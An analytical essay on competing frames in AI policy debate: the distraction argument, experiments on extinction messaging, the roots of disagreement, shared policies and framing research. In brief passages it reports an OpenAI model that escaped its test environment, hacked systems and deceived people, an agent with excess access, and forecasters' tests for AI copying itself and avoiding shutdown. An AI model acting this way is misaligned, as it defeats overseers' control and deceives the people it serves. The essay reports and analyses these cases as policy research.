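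Blocking a data center, however, doesn't change who owns AI. Some AI Populists think data centers are the wrong issue to tie to AI regulation, and construction unions want the jobs that building them creates. A moratorium might help the largest companies, because their existing data centers would become more valuable if nobody could build new ones. Gage describes the moratorium campaign as a way to make room for a broader policy, in which case its success depends on whether that policy follows.

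The best argument for the power frame is that it applies under most predictions about the technology. If AI remains an ordinary tool, its owners will collect the profits and set the terms of work. If it becomes far more capable, they could gain more power than many governments have. The exception is the future that most worries MIRI. Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as predicting that whoever controls a superintelligence would hold power only briefly before the system took over. In that case, it would make little difference whether a billionaire or the public owned the system.

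Gebru combines the two frames. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses AI executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, and of lobbying to police themselves so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture. David Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic, but he wanted fewer rules, while Gebru wants the existing ones enforced. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Duran introduces a podcast with her by asking whether the superintelligence story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

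The claim that AI systems are unreliable is getting harder to defend. Agents now complete about four in ten real freelance projects, so "unreliable" is still fair, but "hype" no longer is. Gebru's argument doesn't depend on the claim. A hiring program that rejects women becomes a bigger problem as it improves at everything else, because more employers will buy it.

### The distraction argument, step by step

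If Gebru is right about the executives' motives, warnings about extinction do more than exaggerate. They draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint, and it has since become the usual objection to the risk-focused frame. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out roughly as follows:

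1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows AI companies to steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

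Swoboda and colleagues reject both premises. They accept that investment in generative AI soared, but think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it took an image generator offline in 2024 over biased and inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes that year and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum, since worry about one danger can make people more alert to others. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

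Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years. That is a reason to check the paper's argument, which has two weak points. Swoboda and colleagues require extinction talk to have all four effects, but a critic needs only one. If the talk only took up legislators' time, it would still be a distraction. Also, Newsom's veto shows that the bill failed, but not how much time legislators had spent on it. A year later he signed SB 53, the transparency law for frontier developers.

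The remaining disagreement is about whether attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some" distraction, because different risks can call for different work. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might not help control a superintelligence. How much the risks compete for attention probably depends on whose attention it is.

### What happens when people read about extinction

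There is now good evidence about the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how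 large its impact would be.

The headlines about extinction did affect people. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted readers, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The results for those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
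|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and after correction for this, only the first study's increase in capability ratings was clearly significant. The one result that favors the critics, the drop of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study. The third study's results make a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

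The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that readers who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. They provide less evidence about priorities, because people can rate themselves as very worried about every risk. Reading five headlines in a survey also differs from following years of news coverage. Hoes worded the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

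### Officials and funders

Critics can accept all of this, because their complaint was mostly about institutions, such as committees with limited hearings and foundations with limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, notes that the experiments leave open how extinction talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites the opposing view that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

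Prominent people in the risk-focused camp have given critics reason to suspect this. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". A funder who took that literally would have no reason to support work on surveillance.

In academic research, however, Silva and Oduro's own figures show that ethics grew alongside safety. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, or from about 4.6% of the total to 6.0%. Papers on race kept a steady share of ethics research. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety. Most of the new safety research is not about doomsday. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concerned controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities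 or biological risks, while most dealt with interpretability, attacks on models, or alignment training.

Funding is very unequal. DAIR's grant from MacArthur was $800,000, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Gage. But the $40 million counts as distraction only if present-harm groups would otherwise have received some of it, and Anthropic was never likely to give it to DAIR. Competition for money is more plausible among foundations that could support either cause. Nobody seems to have measured it, although a researcher could compare those foundations' grants, as well as hearings and agency staff, before and after 2023.

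Present harms may have lost ground in Washington for a simpler reason. The White House's 2025 plan recommended dropping misinformation and diversity from federal AI risk guidelines, and the officials behind it were accelerationists who also had little interest in extinction risk.

### When these groups join the risk-focused camp, and when they refuse

Some writers have tried to connect the frames. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does today can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust the same sources of news may respond badly to a pandemic. From the risk-focused side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments to argue that people should generally assume it is false that one worry about AI distracts from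 another. Advocates of different frames also have a tactical reason to cooperate, since Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern rises when campaigners talk about harms close to people's lives.

Cooperation has been easiest against a common threat. Preemption would have overridden state laws on deepfakes, discrimination and frontier AI together, so its opponents didn't have to agree on which law mattered most. The Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that Gage places among the AI Populists, takes money from teachers' unions and AI industry workers. Its members can oppose the industry's political spending without agreeing on whether AI will kill everyone.

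They tend to refuse when the risk-focused remedy would leave AI companies in charge. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and suggested that the largest firms be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called this "cartelization" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*. They suspected that the real reason for a slowdown was how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, and asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

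Their suspicion about motives is reasonable, since any company in an expensive race would gain if its rivals agreed to spend less, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Existing laws also suit some harms much better than others. A woman rejected by a hiring program can sue the employer, and the threat of such suits may deter other employers. No one would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter a company that expected its system to work.

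Mistrust makes these disagreements worse. Gage writes that the ethics and safety camps compete for "regulatory oxygen" and that the fight over TESCREAL has left "open wounds". Negotiating a joint bill is hard when some in the ethics camp have traced the safety camp's beliefs to eugenics, and some in the safety camp think the ethics camp's work won't matter once everyone is dead. The word "accountability" also causes confusion, because the safety camp uses it to mean model evaluations and the AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Wimbish and Dayen objected to Amodei's plan largely because of who would run it. Putting a slowdown under a public agency with power over the companies would at least remove the complaint about a cartel.

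## What the camps disagree about, and which policies they can share

Which policies the camps can share depends partly on whether they disagree about facts, causes or values. Some disputes might end if both sides waited for the same evidence, but no experiment on an AI system could settle whether AI companies should run their own slowdown.

### Facts, causes or values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this question using the Lex Fridman podcast, which features two- to three-hour conversations with researchers, executives and critics. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind each one, from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models then sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and evaluations of what is good or bad.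 Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

For each topic, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models then looked for points on which the two arguments were incompatible, and picked out the "roots", which don't depend on any other disagreement. If every type of premise were equally contentious, each would make up the same share of the roots as of the arguments. The actual shares were quite different:

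| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On both topics, people disagree mostly about how AI works and what will happen. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because its software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. About a third of the disagreements over AI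 companions concerned values, such as whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person, but the sample was too small to show that values were unusually contentious there.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries the models had also written, and for three quarters of all conclusions, the models had filled in at least one premise the speaker never stated.

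A bigger limitation is that Koçak and colleagues sorted the conclusions by topic before comparing them, so the study measures disagreement only among people discussing the same problem. Much of the conflict between frames is about which problem deserves attention, as when one person fears extinction and another fears biased hiring software, and the study never pairs such people.

Values also matter more in debates about what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about values. One of these is whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent government action.

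The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes an earlier experiment that supports Koçak and colleagues. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in prediction contests. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

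Both groups put about a 90% chance on AI surpassing human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so disbelief in powerful AI doesn't explain their disagreement either. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans reached their continents. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

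The participants were forecasting a probability, which leaves little room for values, although Koçak and colleagues argue that hidden values had every opportunity to surface in such a long exchange. The participants did disagree about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to doubt. This disagreement fits none of the five types of premise, and it may explain why new evidence helps less than one would hope. The participants searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change people's minds, but the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap, on average.

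### What would change people's minds

The camps disagree less about speed than they seem to. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides think AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, so another record score shouldn't change either side's mind. They disagree about what happens when AI does most AI research.

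The best evidence so far is METR's estimate that AI help with coding caused 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also points out that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

Narayanan, who expects people to remain the bottleneck, should reconsider if a laboratory let AI run the whole research process and progress became several times faster. The AI Futures Project should reconsider if AI did nearly all the research for a year or two and progress barely sped up. It would weaken the accelerationists' case if hospitals already had more useful AI tools than they could adopt, because a year without new models would then cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen's "murder" argument implies.

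The signers of the joint statement agree more about control than their earlier exchange suggests. They all consider alignment unsolved, expect tests to miss some misalignment, and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But they still disagree about whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI. If an agent repeatedly defeated properly configured monitoring and access limits, that would be strong evidence against the incrementalists. The sock-puppet agent doesn't quite qualify, because it had more access than it should have.

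The forecasters found one observation that would change both of their groups' views. The skeptics said they would worry more if METR or a similar organization found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If nobody found this by 2030, despite years of progress, the worried group would worry less. MIRI might not worry less, since it expects a dangerous system to hide its abilities. Accelerationists like Andreessen rely on defenders having better AI than attackers, so they should change their minds if an attack did lasting damage that better-equipped defenders could neither prevent nor repair.

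Evidence can't settle who must prove safety, because a burden of proof is a rule for acting before the evidence is available. The Statement on Superintelligence places the burden on developers, and Andreessen rejects any such requirement. Incrementalists place the burden mostly on the government. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and harder to justify: it acts on harms that nobody has demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, requiring a license to train models needs a much stronger justification than requiring incident reports.

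Evidence could still make either rule easier to accept. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports paying for research before restricting anyone. But researchers may have to build something close to a superintelligence to find out how one behaves, whereas astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without bringing it closer. A safety test that experts on all sides trusted would help, because risk-focused people could let developers who passed it continue, and incrementalists could no longer call the requirement speculative. A serious accident that investigators traced to a model would probably influence accelerationists more, especially if existing law left the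 victims without compensation.

The last dispute is over whether rivals would also slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any restriction could hold, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rival states can match the best models within months. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the Future of Life Institute's campaigns would cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). An inspection system that worked in American and Chinese data centers would weaken both objections. If American companies paused and Chinese ones used the time to pull ahead, supporters of unilateral pauses ought to reconsider.

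Views on how quickly AI will transform the economy also affect this dispute. dkalish, reporting in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* on a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor, notes that the arms race with China is prominent in *AI 2027* and somewhat absent from *AI as Normal Technology*. Anyone who expects the transformation to take decades has less reason to fear a rival's six-month lead.

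### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can support the same rule without resolving these disagreements. Legal scholars call the result an "incompletely theorized agreement" and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements to AI researchers divided between near-term and long-term concerns. They think the approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now. Likely subjects for agreement include military AI, disinformation, and norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse.

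Stix and Maas assume that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. A public feud in 2003 between two nanotechnology experts reduced their field to a caricature. These examples offer some support for the assumption, but governments may listen to united experts mainly when they already like the advice.

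Such agreements can collapse without warning when circumstances change, and they can cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. Stix and Maas also warn against agreeing only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which they call the worst of both worlds.

The joint statement is mostly specific. Its signers want laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety measures, regular independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbors for outside researchers. Their reasons differ. The AI Futures Project fears that a company will automate its research in secret and set off an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to one, but think transparency is useful anyway.

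In another respect, the statement is not a pure example of what Stix and Maas describe, because the signers agree about the next few years as well as about policy. Some of them attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong near-term disagreements and found none. They all think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything humans can, and that things would stop being normal if such a system arrived within a decade. Their agreement therefore may not outlast the arrival of strong AGI, for which the three signers from the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

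One expectation the signers shared was that AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months after they wrote this, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticized the report, partly because the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long, but accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks. This shows how quickly the assumptions behind an agreement can change, but it doesn't weaken the case for audits.

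The statement also deals mainly with gathering information. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous, the AI Futures Project would presumably want the government to stop its release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would first ask whether defenses outside the model were enough. The signers have postponed that argument, but they are working together on measurements that could inform it. In a related project, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. If both sides said in advance which results on such tasks would worry them, they would know when to renegotiate.

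Only two camps took part in the joint statement. In March 2026, groups from the left, the right and several faiths joined the Future of Life Institute in a broader set of demands. According to Dawn, these included labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. People can support these specific demands without believing in superintelligence. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) starts from two more abstract goals, arguing that humanity needs to keep meaningful agency alongside AI and needs a stable global security system. Hardly anyone would object to either goal, so agreeing on them would leave most policy disputes unresolved.

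### Eight policies and five frames

The table below compares the positions of particular people and groups, who may not represent everyone who shares their frame. "Implied" marks a position that follows from a broader one. For example, Andreessen said in 2023 that AI needed no new laws, which rules out mandatory disclosure. A dash means that the works discussed so far take no clear position.

| Policy | Accelerationist | Risk-focused | Incrementalist | Present-harm | Power |
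|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Implied opposition: Andreessen | Support: Asterisk | Support: Asterisk | Support: Stix and Maas | Support, through subpoenas: Gage |
| Incident reporting | Implied opposition: Andreessen | Support: AI Futures Project | Support: Knight First Amendment Institute | — | — |
| Outside audits | Division: White House for government testing, Andreessen against new laws | Support: Asterisk | Support: Asterisk | — | — |
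| Liability | Division: a16z for rules on harmful use, against rules on development | Support: Dawn | Division: Knight First Amendment Institute sees both uses and limits | Support: Gebru | Support, under existing laws: Wimbish and Dayen |
| Licensing | Implied opposition: a16z | Implied support: Amodei | Opposition: Knight First Amendment Institute | — | — |
| Export controls | Division: White House for new controls, Trump for some chip sales | Implied support: MIRI | Division: Knight First Amendment Institute against, Kapoor and Narayanan milder | — | — |
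| Preemption | Support: Gage | Implied opposition: Gage | Implied opposition: Knight First Amendment Institute | Opposition: Gage | Opposition: Gage |
| Ban on superintelligence | Opposition: Andreessen | Division: Gage | Division: Knight First Amendment Institute against, Narayanan for regulating full self-improvement | Implied support: Gebru and Torres | Division: Bannon for, Wimbish and Dayen against alarm |

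Transparency has the widest support, although not everyone wants the same information. An auditor might ask for test results, while Congress could also subpoena emails about lobbying.

Licensing divides the risk-focused and incrementalist camps most clearly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can build powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate the market and make ordinary risks worse. A compromise wouldn't help much, because a moderately strict license could fail to contain a superintelligence and still shut out small companies.

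Incrementalists have become a little more tolerant of export controls. A year after rejecting them, Kapoor and Narayanan called chip controls a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, though they still doubted that the controls would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Two of the entries on preemption are inferences. Gage reports that pro-safety committees spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, in a congressional primary he lost. Committees that spent that much on him presumably don't want Congress to override his law. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, ideally competing with each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of federal rules.

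The dashes are all in the present-harm and power columns because most of the eight policies come from arguments among the other three camps. If the list had included antitrust cases, public ownership and better pay for data workers, most of the dashes would have been in those three camps' columns.

### What people mean by "safety"

Some apparent agreement on policy is a misunderstanding. Suppose a bill requires outside auditors to check frontier models for "safety". Going by Gage's glossary, a sponsor from the AI safety camp would expect tests of whether a model deceives its developers or helps build weapons. An AI ethicist would look for error rates by race and sex. A MAGA Populist would want to know how the model talks to children, and an investor on the tech right would see the audits as a cost designed to keep start-ups out.

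They could argue for months without noticing their disagreement, because the word fits all of these uses. It would become clear when an agency had to write the tests and divide a limited budget among them.

A narrower term doesn't always solve the problem. Within the child-safety coalition, Gage finds that Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to have a duty of care and to check users' ages. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, regard age checks as an ID checkpoint on the internet. "Democratize AI" is just as ambiguous. a16z uses it to mean deregulating open-source models, while the AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access.

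People rarely notice that they need to define such terms. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. Stix and Maas recommend tying an agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. A bill written that way would probably lose some sponsors early, but the rest would know what they were supporting before an agency began to enforce it.

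## Which frames change public opinion

Sponsors who agree on what a safety bill means still have to interest voters in it, so campaigners test their messages the way companies test advertisements. Most of these tests measure whether people agree with a message. Getting people to rank AI above the cost of rent is harder than getting them to agree, and getting them to sign a petition or change their vote is harder still.

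### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different message, and then ask everyone the same questions. A control group usually reads nothing. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the messages. An ordinary poll can't show whether a message persuaded people or they already believed it.

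Framing experiments usually show each person one frame, unopposed, whereas voters hear several. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, compares people who read one side's frames with people who read both sides'. A frame works partly by bringing a consideration to mind, such as free speech when a hate group wants to hold a rally. An opposing frame brings up a rival consideration, such as public safety, and people then tend to rely on whichever they already valued more. Two equally strong opposing frames therefore largely cancel out. A strong frame tends to beat a weak one even if people hear the weak one more often, and the weak one can backfire.

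The closest test of this for AI comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and published their plan beforehand. The control group read nothing. Everyone else read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. The optimistic one promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one did both. Compared with the control group, the statements had these effects, in percentage points:

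| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

In the first row, the optimistic and pessimistic effects add up to 4.1 points, almost exactly the effect of the balanced statement. Adding the rival argument reduced the pessimistic frame's effect on demand for intervention by about 40% and its effect on mentions of job losses by more than half, but eliminated neither. However, one politician calmly giving both sides is a mild form of competition, and two opponents attacking each other might shrink the effects further.

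The statements' effects on support for specific policies were less logical. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps reading anything about AI makes people want more policy of every kind. The effects did differ for some policies. For example, people who read the pessimistic statement clearly favored taxing robots more than people who read the optimistic one did.

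### What FrameWorks tested

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* contains the most detailed tests of present-harm and power messages. The institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, released this work in May 2026 but ran the survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before ChatGPT was released.

The three surveys had 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American participants. Each person either read one short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. There were 32 messages in all, which works out at roughly 225 people per group. Some defined AI or compared it to something familiar. Others appealed to fairness, rights or justice, described the people who build AI, or blamed a system rigged by the wealthy. The FrameWorks Institute converted the answers to a 100-point scale and charted these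 changes relative to the control group:

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.2% and −3.0% |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People take part at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
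| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI "amplifies" bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |

These changes in belief are small and were measured minutes after reading, and some may be due to chance. With 32 messages and five sets of questions, the institute could make at least 160 comparisons. About eight would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no message had any effect, and the institute describes no correction for this. Its recommendations also draw on 100 interviews and six focus groups.

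Several frames failed. Defining AI as a process that finds patterns in data did not, by itself, teach people that AI can be biased. The echo metaphor worked only when the message also mentioned power, but the institute compared each version only with the control group, not with the other version. Of the three values in the second survey, only justice appears in the recommendations. The two "rigged system" messages, which were closest to campaigners' power frame, appear in none of the charts.

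The most important gap is that the institute charts no effects on support for policy, although participants also rated measures such as independent audits, a federal AI regulator and a right to sue AI companies. Nor does it chart effects on how much participants said they cared about biased AI or whether it would affect their vote. Because the institute recommends frames, it would presumably have shown a clear gain in support for audits if it had found one.

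The definitions also calmed some people in focus groups and interviews who had said AI could think for itself and might take over. They were reassured to read that it has no awareness or consciousness. The institute counts this as a success, because people can then concentrate on harms they can do something about. But MIRI's argument about takeover doesn't require consciousness, so the reassurance doesn't answer it. The institute, which focuses on present harms, is recommending wording that lowers concern about a takeover. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that talk of takeover distracts people from present harms, a complaint that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't support.

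### Do extinction messages mobilize people?

Even some people who fear an AI catastrophe want campaigners to talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that lobbyists and officials decide an issue when the public doesn't treat it as important, and that years of extinction warnings haven't made AI important to voters. They give three psychological reasons why the warnings haven't worked. People push away reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so an AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic to them. And nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover, whereas parents can easily imagine losing a child.

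They would therefore start with jobs and children. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit it might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw a series of messages, four at a time, and chose the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs ranked first and children second, while extinction ranked last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction rose only to fourth.

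This is good evidence that a campaigner with room for one message should not choose extinction, but weaker evidence that extinction messages don't work. The study had no control group, and the least compelling of six themes can still persuade people. It also tested only three messages per theme, so one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health average. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their three psychological reasons apply to AI.

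The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this issue, published a poll around the same time. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result above, because people can consider extinction an excellent reason not to build something and still find a message about their job more compelling.

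Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one awkward precedent, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion about nuclear war, a risk that is both deadly and abstract. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, a real AI incident should make catastrophic risk easier to believe.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Both groups now found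 catastrophic risk plausible. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to scripts at random, and they had made other changes to the script, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. They published no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Polls from the autumn are consistent with the idea that fear of losing control of AI had become common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A year earlier, jobs had easily outranked extinction, but the two questions differ. "Human control" describes a remedy and doesn't mention death, so its popularity is consistent with the idea that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. The poll also came after AI executives had publicly called for a slowdown, so it can't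 separate the effect of the wording from that of the news.

### How voters react to abundance and China

Accelerationist messages do worse with the public than in Washington. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Participants in the Engagious groups didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and economic growth. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

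National security wording may even lose supporters. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 71% backed mandatory safety tests before release, but only 59% backed federal national-security testing of the most capable models. Republicans also preferred the safety version, by 72% to 65%. The two proposals differ in more than the label, so the gap only suggests a framing effect. Export controls are an exception, with support from 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of them favored a binding international agreement, while accelerationists draw a very different conclusion from the same worry.

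No randomized experiment appears to have compared the extinction, jobs, children, China and corporate-power frames and then measured participants' views on named bills. Such an experiment would be much more useful than these scattered results. The evidence for child-safety messages in particular comes mostly from the ranking test.

### How people make sense of AI outside experiments

Outside surveys, people form their views of AI from whatever reaches them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studies this process using 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million tweets, and 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Even the professionals had trouble keeping up, explaining AI to others, deciding who was responsible for its harms, and weighing one goal against another. One man who worked on AI policy said in 2023 that he had difficulty "thinking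 beyond the weekend".

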